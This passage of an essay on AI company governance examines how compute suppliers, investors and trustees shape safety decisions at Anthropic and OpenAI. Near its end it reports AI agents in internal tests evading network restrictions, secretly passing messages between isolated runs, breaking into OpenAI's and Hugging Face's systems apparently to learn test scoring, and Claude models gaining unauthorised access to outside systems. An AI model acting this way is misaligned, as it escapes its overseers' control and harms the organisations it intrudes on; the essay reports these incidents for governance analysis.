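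Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The company told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its capacity, and that it has underestimated its needs before. With plenty of cash, it can outbid other buyers for existing chips, but it can do little to speed up a data centre that won't open until 2028.

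Software makes switching even slower. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips need different low-level programs to run a model efficiently, so engineers who have tuned a model for one family must redo part of that work for another. Anthropic runs Claude on all three families and on AMD's chips, so it has already done much of this work.

Moving is still expensive. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move out of the data centres of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That includes spare capacity, reworked systems and slower service. Anthropic could afford this, but the estimate assumes that another supplier has room, and Anthropic was due to rent more computing capacity from SpaceXAI by the end of the year.

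### What a contract adds to a shareholding

A supplier that also invests has rights as a shareholder and rights under its contract. As a shareholder it can vote if its shares carry votes, sell its stake, or sue directors who break their duties. Under the contract it may be able to:

- delay delivery, or serve other customers first when chips are scarce;
- charge more at renewal;
- end the agreement after giving notice;
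- refuse consent to something the company has agreed not to do alone, such as hiring another supplier.

Suppose a steward holds back a model for three months, and a supplier objects. The supplier owns 14% of the company in non-voting stock, so it can do almost nothing at a stockholders' meeting. But if the company wants more chips next year, the supplier can offer them to a rival first. It doesn't have to mention the delayed model, so the steward may never know whether the delay was the reason.

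A good contract limits this power. A supplier that has promised a fixed amount of computing at a fixed price until 2033 has few lawful ways to punish a customer before then. A steward therefore has reason to read the supply contracts as carefully as the charter, before the company signs them.

### What strategic investors want

A venture capital fund mainly wants its shares to gain value, while a strategic investor also wants something for its own business. Weiss lists early access to a startup's technology and staff, new demand for the investor's products, and an inexpensive way to learn about a market it might enter later.

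These investors supply much of the money in AI. From January to mid-October 2023, deals that included a corporate investor accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups. That figure includes other investors' money in those deals, so the corporations' own share was smaller.

Weiss also cites a survey by Ilya Strebulaev and Amanda Ying Wang of 79 corporate venture units, the arms through which large companies invest in startups. Only 11% gave financial goals a higher priority than strategic ones, though the other 89% may include some that ranked the two equally. The survey covers venture units in general, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon made their biggest AI investments directly. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that a corporate investor cares only about the value of its stake.

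A cap on profits works poorly on an investor that also supplies computing. Suppose a cloud company's stake in a startup is worth far more than the cap allows it to collect. A three-month delay to a new model then costs it nothing as a shareholder. But if customers of that model would have used $400 million of the cloud company's computing a month, the delay costs it $1.2 billion in sales, or $360 million in profit at a 30% margin. Capping the return on its shares or removing its votes would not reduce that loss.

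Weiss points out that a deal with the startup, even at a fair market price, gives a shareholder a way to profit outside its capped shares. He mentions reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies in which Altman had interests, including the fusion company Helion.

What a supplier gains from a product also determines how it is likely to use its power. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) describes how those three companies own part of Anthropic, rent computing to it, sell Claude through their cloud platforms and offer competing models. Anthropic pays cloud platforms fees on nearly half of its sales. A delay to Claude would cost the three companies some of those fees, though it might help their own models. SpaceXAI makes a rival model, Grok, so it might welcome a delay.

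### OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so it supplied much of OpenAI's money and nearly all its computing. Weiss notes that critics thought this gave Microsoft great influence over OpenAI's managers, or even effective control.

Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI loosened as OpenAI's computing needs grew. In 2024 Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could use some of Oracle's data centres. In January 2025 a right of first refusal replaced exclusivity for new capacity, so OpenAI could go to another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide it.

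Microsoft still had a say in the restructuring that OpenAI wanted to complete that year. It had to agree to exchange its claim on capped profits for stock in the new corporation, and press reports treated its approval as essential. This consent right let Microsoft block the transaction but gave it no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

The right was valuable because OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion of SoftBank's money if it missed its year-end deadline, so a long negotiation threatened to cost OpenAI much more than Microsoft. The companies announced a preliminary agreement in September and final terms on 28 October:

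- Microsoft received about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.
- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing.
- Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

The agreement also changed the nonprofit board's power to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence had not covered such systems, so the board could in principle keep OpenAI's most powerful technology from Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Under the new terms, an independent panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft's rights extend to models made afterwards, with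 safety guardrails.

So a supplier can weaken a steward's formal power through negotiation, even when the steward keeps every seat on the board. The published terms don't show what OpenAI got in return for this change. An outside panel might also judge the question more honestly than either company, since both had a lot of money at stake.

OpenAI quickly used its new freedom, agreeing in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. It had already reportedly agreed to spend $300 billion with Oracle. Microsoft could no longer stop OpenAI's work by refusing to build more computing capacity, but OpenAI had also committed to several very large payments.

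### DeepMind and its single owner

After Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, the lab depended on Google for everything, and its founders spent years seeking more independence. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without granting the structure.

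DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. To operate outside Google, it would have needed new sources of both money and computing. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the company, its code and its chips.

The DeepMind case is limited evidence about the power of computing suppliers, because Google owned DeepMind outright and could refuse it independence without threatening to withhold anything. A supplier with no stake in the company would have had to rely on its contract. DeepMind's founders had also sold the company before the main negotiations over its independence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic set up their outside control while investors were still competing to fund them.

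### Anthropic's suppliers

The table lists Anthropic's largest supply agreements. Most of the terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the higher minimum for Google comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Agreed spending | Length and early exit | Supplier's own money in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To 2033; Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Stock, and up to $10 billion more on conditions |
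| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To 2036; same exit terms as Google | Stock, and up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033; same, and Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives | Stock |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None reported |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Five-year leases | About $1 billion of stock, and up to $42 billion of loans for rent |

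These companies hold mostly or entirely non-voting Class N stock. Zinner adds that Nvidia, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought the same class at the listing. The suppliers' influence on Anthropic therefore depends far more on their contracts than on their shares.

Google can defer part of its remaining financing for Anthropic if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed levels, which Anthropic says it has always exceeded. If the trust's directors delayed a model and revenue then missed the target, Google could hold back the money without objecting to the delay. Anthropic has enough cash to do without $10 billion, but a poorer company with the same clause would have to weigh that loss when deciding whether to delay a model.

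Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can use Broadcom's loan only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. Interest is normally 9% a year but rises to 13% on notes issued during a period of breach, which adds $40 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed through those notes. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

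Broadcom also has a lot to lose if Anthropic fails. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion to buy chips for lease to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the company is supporting the chips' resale value for the lenders with first claim on them. So a threat by Broadcom to ruin Anthropic over a safety decision would not be very believable.

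SpaceXAI could make a more believable threat. Anthropic expected all of SpaceXAI's capacity to be running in December 2026. Once it is, Anthropic's bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice the monthly average of Google's minimum. If SpaceXAI gave notice in spring 2027, Anthropic would have 90 days to leave. Replacement computing ordered on the day of the notice would normally arrive 9 to 15 months after the old capacity was gone.

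Anthropic has other capacity on the way, so the gap would probably be smaller. SpaceXAI would also lose $3.1 billion a month unless it found another tenant or used the chips for Grok. Since it competes with Anthropic, it seems more likely to use the notice period to get a higher price than to demand an early release of Claude.

### How large are the commitments?

Reports of Anthropic's spending commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion, which covers only future leases of computing and infrastructure, not contracts that require Anthropic to buy cloud services without a lease. Mowshowitz put all the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

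The breakdown from Global Data Center Hub may explain the difference between the two numbers. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. It then added about $245 billion of obligations. These amounts add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is only a rough check. The $417 billion probably includes leases that Anthropic signed after June.

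Anthropic later listed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases through 2045 in its November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's own figure replaces the $800 billion estimate. The next table compares each amount with the company's roughly $200 billion of cash after the listing.

| Amount | What it counts | Share that $200 billion would cover |
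|---|---|---|
| $70.7 billion | Payments due in the year after 30 September 2026 | All of it, almost three times over |
| $417 billion | Future leases | 48% |
| About $800 billion | All commitments, as estimated in October | 25% |
| $900.9 billion | All commitments, as Anthropic reported in November | 22% |

Anthropic doesn't need to have the whole amount now, because it will earn revenue over those 19 years. It can also avoid part of the bill in some cases, such as by ending the SpaceXAI agreements early. The first row matters most to a steward deciding whether to delay a model in 2027, and the company looks safe on that row. By 2029, Anthropic may have spent the cash, and its bills will be larger.

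### Several suppliers, and bills that don't shrink

A company that gets all its computing from one supplier has to stop work if it loses that supplier. A company that gets a quarter from each of four suppliers still has three quarters after losing one, provided that its software runs on the remaining chips, so it can put off some research and keep serving customers. Its steward can refuse a supplier's demand with much less fear of closing the company. In the bargaining model, the company's chance of surviving a refusal is higher.

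However, the company may have to promise each of four suppliers years of payments to get them to build for it. Suppose it earns $6 billion a month and spends $4 billion on computing, which leaves $2 billion for everything else. A safety delay then cuts monthly revenue by a quarter, to $4.5 billion. If the computing bill falls with use, it drops to $3 billion and the company has $1.5 billion left. If the bill is fixed, the company has only $0.5 billion left.

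Anthropic's position resembles the fixed case. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But its customers can mostly cut their use or leave with little notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's warning: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

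This kind of pressure is hard for a steward to deal with because nobody is making a threat that the steward could test by refusing. An investor who threatens to leave may back down, and a supplier may prefer a delayed product to a bankrupt customer, but the company owes money for unused chips whether or not anyone meant to pressure it. The trust's directors might approve a risky model because the company needs the revenue, even though every supplier would have accepted a delay.

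Fixed bills do have two advantages for safety. A company that must pay for its chips anyway can use them to test a model during a delay at little extra cost. Suppliers with guaranteed minimum payments also lose less from a delay than suppliers who earn only when customers use the product. Both advantages last only while the company can pay, so a steward should ask how long the company could meet its minimum payments if revenue stopped growing.

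Anthropic has begun to take over part of the suppliers' role by leasing chips directly and placing them in buildings that others operate for it. The first such data centre opened in 2026. This arrangement gives Anthropic more choice of chips, since it can fill a building with whichever make is available when construction ends. But some of the power and building agreements last 20 years, while the leases on Broadcom's equipment last five, so Anthropic may be tied to a site long after it has replaced the chips inside.

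### What suppliers have actually done

Among suppliers, Microsoft's use of its position is the best documented. It bargained over OpenAI's restructuring and received a large stake, a sales contract and broader rights to future models. In November 2023 it also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and objected to candidates for the nonprofit's board. These disputes over money, technology and leadership affected who would make safety decisions and what powers those people would have. They don't show Microsoft threatening to withhold computing unless OpenAI dropped a safety measure.

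An earlier episode involved a safety decision more directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the test used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that it had included an early version of GPT-4. If Kokotajlo's account is right, Microsoft bypassed the review instead of pressing OpenAI to change its result, which it could do because it already had the model.

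The evidence about Anthropic is mostly about what suppliers could do rather than what they have done. Zinner also writes that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure the company. A supplier might never need to, if managers who want more chips next year avoid decisions that would annoy it.

Outsiders would struggle to detect that because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it published, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's financing. The trustees can ask the company for the full versions. The revenue targets would be a good place to start, because they would show how long a delay could last before Google gained the right to withhold its money.

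## Do stewards judge risks better than insiders?

Stewards have less reason than insiders to release a product they know is harmful, but they may be worse at recognising one. Which difference matters more depends on the product and who the stewards are. By late 2026 OpenAI's safety committee included two AI safety researchers, while Anthropic's trustees came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics.

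### Bad motives and honest mistakes

Weiss borrows his way of comparing decision-makers from *Principal Costs* (2017), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire. The paper examines investors (principals) and the managers who act for them (agents). Selfish conduct creates conflict costs, and honest mistakes create competence costs. Investors and managers can each cause both, so moving control from one group to the other reduces some costs and raises others.

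*Principal Costs* gives the example of Mark, who wants to invest his savings but knows little about stocks. If he picks them himself, he will make honest mistakes. If he hires Peggy, an expert, she will probably make fewer, but she might be lazy or dishonest. Mark can fire her, but when her results are poor he has to work out whether she is bad at the job or just unlucky. Because he can't judge stocks, he isn't well placed to judge her either, and he may keep a bad adviser or fire a good one.

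Weiss puts society in Mark's place as a "notional" principal, so called because the managers of an AI company do not legally act for it. From society's point of view, ideal managers would release every product that does more good than harm and no others, and would make each as beneficial as they could. Real managers fall short because they gain from a harmful product, for example through a sales bonus, or because they misjudge a product. They may, for instance, keep a safe and useful one off the market.

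Goshen and Squire conclude that no structure is best for every company. They note that careful studies find no consistent link between stockholders' power and company performance, although that could also mean structure hardly matters. They want lawmakers to presume that each company has chosen well unless there is a clear market failure. That presumption doesn't carry over easily to AI risk, because the public takes no part in negotiating a company's charter, and harm to outsiders is a standard example of market failure.

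### Technical skill and policy skill

Weiss uses two examples to show that a product can require mainly technical skill (understanding the system) or mainly policy skill (foreseeing its effects on society).

If an AI system controlled nuclear missiles and selected targets by a method nobody could inspect, anyone could see that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. But only someone with technical skill could begin to estimate how likely that loss of control is.

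The other is a program that chooses music from a listener's history, age and similar details. Most directors could understand how it works, but it is much harder to say whether it would narrow people's tastes, strengthen their cultural prejudices or hurt unfamiliar musicians' chances of finding an audience. Technical skill is little help in judging these effects, so a steward with a background in public policy might well judge them better than the program's inventor.

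A general-purpose AI model raises both types of question. The economic effects of automating office work resemble the music case, while the danger that a model escapes human control resembles the missile case. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, expects that if superintelligent systems were built without better alignment methods, people would permanently lose control of them, and most people could then die. Seeing that this would be bad takes no policy skill, but even a leading specialist can give only a rough estimate of the risk. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these numbers subjective.

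Weiss thinks outsiders will rarely match founders in technical skill. Founders have worked on their particular problem for months or years, while directors mostly deal with high-level decisions. Even a director with the same training would know less about the product. The gap is widest before a product exists, when outsiders have nothing to observe.

This argument fits a startup of ten people better than a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders also have to learn many technical details from their staff. Founders can be overconfident too. Someone who has spent years on a technology may notice a fault that outsiders would miss but still underestimate the harm it could do.

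### An invented comparison

Suppose a company develops 100 products, of which 20 are harmful. Releasing a harmful product does society 10 units of harm, and blocking a safe one does 2. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones at any AI company.

If insiders are in charge, they spot 90% of the harmful products but release a third of those anyway. They also block 5% of the safe ones by mistake. Stewards never knowingly release harmful products, but they spot only 60% of them and block 15% of the safe ones.

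| | Insiders | Stewards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful products released knowingly | 6 | 0 |
| Harmful products released by mistake | 2 | 8 |
| Safe products blocked by mistake | 4 | 12 |
| Conflict costs | 60 | 0 |
| Competence costs | 28 | 104 |
| Total cost to society | 88 | 104 |

The stewards and the insiders each release eight harmful products, but the stewards do worse because they block eight more safe ones, so society loses another 16. Each extra percentage point of harmful products the stewards spot reduces that loss by 2, so they match the insiders when they spot eight points more, or 68%, and do better above that.

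Stewards would also do better if the insiders were greedier. If insiders released half of the harmful products they spotted, instead of a third, their total would rise to 118.

The answer also depends on the size of the harm. If each harmful product did society 100 units of harm instead of 10, and blocking a safe one still did 2, stewards would do better than insiders once they spotted about 61% of harmful products. When a mistake could be catastrophic, who lets fewer disasters through matters much more than who blocks fewer safe products.

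Stewards can also ask insiders for advice. Weiss points out that a steward has no obvious reason to doubt founders who warn that their own profitable product is dangerous. But when founders correctly say that a feature is safe, a steward who suspects their motives may block it anyway. Advice therefore does more to stop dangerous products than to prevent unnecessary delays.

Suppose the insiders in the example warn the stewards about the 12 harmful products they would have blocked themselves, but keep quiet about the six they want to release. They don't know about the other two. The stewards then have to find only these eight themselves. If they catch two of the eight and still block 12 safe products, the total cost is 84, lower than under the insiders alone. But these eight are probably the hardest to catch, because the insiders are hiding six and have missed the other two.

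### Anthropic's trustees

In October 2026 Anthropic's trust appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist known for helping to show that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs is the trust's first physicist. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

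Stubbs joined three other trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel prize for economics. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said when Bernanke joined that his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workforces and economies.

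The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions. But trustees who hope to work for the company have a reason to please its managers, even if they own none of its stock. Requiring trustees to wait two years before taking a job there would reduce this conflict, though it might deter some good candidates.

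Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher, which supports his view. The first five trustees included one, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 to work for the US government.

The three directors whom loops lists as the trust's choices also have general backgrounds. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and later worked in the White House, and Vas Narasimhan has led the drugmaker Novartis. Narasimhan's experience may be the most relevant, because drug companies have to decide when the evidence is good enough to release a risky product.

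Anthropic intended this breadth. In its January announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said that advanced AI would affect global health, international security and society as a whole, as well as technology and business. A former central banker and a national security specialist may judge questions like those in the music example better than a machine learning researcher would.

Trustees also don't need to assess every model themselves. Their main power is to choose directors, so they could appoint a safety researcher to the board and ask other specialists for advice. The board seat that Jay Kreps left empty gave them a chance to do this.

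This is a reasonable defence, but trustees who rely on experts have Mark's problem. If one researcher tells them that a test proves a model safe, and another says the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, the trustees have to decide whom to believe. Stubbs doesn't specialise in AI safety, but he may help because his career has involved drawing conclusions from difficult measurements. He uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when models give different answers to the same question.

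### OpenAI's directors and safety committee

OpenAI's safety committee has more technical expertise. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI says his research includes automated ways of testing whether AI models are robust. Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did early work on training models with human feedback, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

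The other members named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel (Fortune, 2024). Nakasone once led the National Security Agency, so he knows about protecting secrets from foreign governments. D'Angelo is a former chief technology officer of Facebook. Of the directors who dismissed Altman, only he is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy. If the membership has otherwise stayed the same, two of the committee's five members are specialists in AI safety.

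The committee also has less of a conflict of interest than it did at first. Altman was an original member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when the committee gained the power to delay launches.

The Foundation's full board looks more like an ordinary company's. In July 2026 it added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY. Both also joined the board of the business. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) takes the appointments as a sign that OpenAI is preparing to list on the stock market. As *Principal Costs* notes, someone can be good at one activity and bad at another. The two bankers can probably judge the terms of a listing very well, but that is weak evidence of whether they can judge the dangers of a model.

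OpenAI's arrangement therefore separates the two skills better than Anthropic's. Specialists review models, and a broader board handles everything else. The separation works only if the broader board does not interfere with the specialists.

Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help change this. His appointment therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI is safe. He asked people to judge OpenAI and its rivals by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the committee's expertise will matter when the committee delays a model or requires a change that the managers did not want.

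### Lessons from banks

Nobody can yet compare many AI companies that have expert stewards with those that have inexpert ones. Banks are a partial substitute, because they oversee risk in different ways and the 2008 financial crisis showed which banks had taken too much risk.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, scored about 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. For example, a bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or if the board's risk committee met often. Banks with high scores before the crisis had a smaller share of bad loans during it, and their stock lost less on its worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also had a lower risk of extreme losses.

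Reporting lines seem to matter too. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

The evidence on expert directors is less encouraging. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything. More likely, the experts supported risks that looked good for stockholders at the time.

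Expertise seems to have helped these directors serve the stockholders, which was their goal. A bank's stockholders keep the profits when a risk pays off, while depositors, insurers or taxpayers may bear part of the loss when it doesn't. A steward with the same expertise but no incentive to take such risks might have made the opposite decision. If so, adding experts could make a company more dangerous when they join a board that answers to investors, but safer when they join a steward. The three studies don't test this, because none of them includes stewards.

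These studies also can't establish causation. Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans, in which case the officers deserve only some of the credit. They mostly measured losses to the banks rather than harm to the public. And banks have decades of data on loan defaults, while AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by models.

Still, the results suggest that a steward could make an inexpensive improvement by insisting that the company's head of safety have a senior rank and report directly to the board. Bad news then wouldn't have to pass through a chief executive who wants to launch.

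### Would independent directors choose what is best for society?

Roberto Tallarita (2023) doubts that independence is enough. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, he drew lessons from Altman's dismissal and return. He accepted that directors whom investors cannot fire are less likely to do what investors want, but asked, "are they more likely to choose what is best for society?"

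Taking away the profit motive leaves open what stewards will want instead. Concern for their reputations may make them too cautious. If a steward approves a model that causes a disaster, people will know whom to blame, but few will ever hear about a useful medicine that a blocked model would have helped to discover. On the other hand, stewards who like the founders, enjoy the position and want another term may avoid asking awkward questions. Both are conflicts between what suits the steward and what is good for society, even though no money changes hands.

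Weiss accepts that no safeguard against such conflicts is completely reliable, but he thinks stewards will be somewhat less conflicted than managers who openly seek profit. This comparison seems right. In the invented example, stewards could knowingly release one or two harmful products to stay on good terms with the founders, and their conflicts would still do far less harm than those of insiders who release six.

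According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, Tallarita suggests that AI companies appoint directors with more varied viewpoints and greater "cognitive distance" than usual, and reward them for spending time on the job and arguing openly.

Cognitive distance could help because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, the insiders missed two of the harmful products. A steward who had spent years in the same laboratory might miss them too, while someone from medicine or aviation might catch one of them, despite being worse at spotting faults in general.

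It can be hard to find someone who is both technically skilled and an outsider. Christiano knows how OpenAI trains its models because he used to work there, but he may also share some of its researchers' assumptions. The OpenAI Foundation nonetheless describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. Stubbs is more of an outsider and knows less about how models fail. A group with both kinds of people would probably judge risks better than either kind alone, as long as its members listen to one another.

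Stewards also have less time to study the risks than insiders, who work on the company's models all day. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, Stubbs is a professor, and D'Angelo is chief executive of the website Quora. A part-time steward may have only a few evenings to read the evidence on a launch that hundreds of people have prepared for months, so even a well-chosen expert could end up relying on the managers' summary.

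Tallarita thinks that good boards can help for a while but cannot deal with the most extreme dangers of AI. Control rights are useful when something unforeseen happens, because they settle who decides what to do. But if the AI system is out of control, the person with the right to switch it off may be unable to do so. He therefore wants governments to impose legal controls like those on nuclear weapons and dangerous biological materials. Stewards worried about this danger would have to act before anyone builds or releases such a system, when they have the least evidence that they are right.

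## Does it get easier for outsiders as the technology matures?

Outsiders can judge a technology more easily once its behavior is well understood. The companies building the most advanced AI have established products and large revenues, but each new model can still behave in ways its developer did not expect. Evaluators who work inside the companies can tell a steward a good deal about one model, but they cannot replace years of experience with it, and they have no power to stop a release.

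### Before and after there is a product

Weiss thinks the founders' advantage over outsiders is greatest before a product exists, and that it grows with the novelty and complexity of the technology. He therefore counts maturity among the conditions that favour a steward, but he does not trace how the advantage shrinks or say how mature the technology must be.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for fractures in X-rays. In the first year, only its developers have much idea where it fails. After five years and ten million scans, hospitals have records of the fractures it missed, and a steward can compare its error rate with a radiologist's. The developers still understand the program far better than she does, but she needs less of their knowledge to decide whether hospitals should keep using it.

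Experience like this matters because directors are not involved in the company's daily work. Weiss quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, who described his job there as "really not around day-to-day operations but governance".

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Directors who cannot check a proposal often approve it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have little real authority if a subordinate knows much more and checking the subordinate's proposals would take too much time or money. Unlike investors and suppliers, who get their way by withholding something, a well-informed subordinate doesn't have to threaten anyone.

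In the basic model, a boss and a subordinate can choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some projects are so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite. With probability α it is also hers, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. She approves it, because on average that beats doing nothing. Before the cost of investigating, her average gain is

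B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α].

Suppose the boss is a steward and the subordinate is a founder, with B = 100, e = 0.9 and α = 0.7. If the steward manages to inform herself only 20% of the time, the founder's proposal goes through in 72% of cases and the average gain is 70.4. If good advice raises her figure to 60% while her legal rights stay the same, his proposal goes through in 36% of cases and the average gain rises to 85.2.

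Closer checking can discourage a subordinate from investigating, because he expects the boss to overrule him. If the founder's e fell from 0.9 to 0.3 as the steward's E rose to 0.6, the average gain would be 68.4, slightly lower than at the start. A fall that steep seems unlikely at an AI company, where managers and customers also want to know how a model performs. But researchers might write less down if they thought every doubtful result would cause a delay.

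The model fits AI badly in one respect, because it assumes a bad proposal leaves the boss no worse off than doing nothing, whereas a bad release can do great harm. Suppose the founder's favourite has a 70% chance of being worth 100 to society and a 30% chance of doing 300 of harm. Approving it unchecked is worth −20 on average, so an uninformed steward should refuse. If the possible harm were only 100, approving would be worth 40. A steward therefore needs a rough idea of the worst outcome before she can sensibly trust a recommendation, and that is especially hard to estimate for a new technology.

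### Is frontier AI settling down?

The AI industry has matured quickly as a business, and outsiders can test the models it sells as often as they like, but what they learn about one model only partly applies to the next. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. A steward who knew how earlier models behaved would have had to check which of those behaviors remained.

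Developers are also still finding out what their own models have done. In *WHO CAN SAY NO?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July 2026. The agents also passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

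An investigation published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, but that motive is still an inference, even after an outside investigation.

A right to information lets a steward learn only what the company itself knows. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If a trustee had asked about break-ins the week before the search, the company would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

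The companies' written safety plans also suggest that the field is young. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' plans against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Few people would have thought to test for a secret message board, but most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet.

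Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. The scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and actual practice may be better or worse. But if the explanation is right, even a company that wanted to tell its steward how dangerous a model was would often lack a reliable way to find out.

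### What OpenAI's board said it was not told

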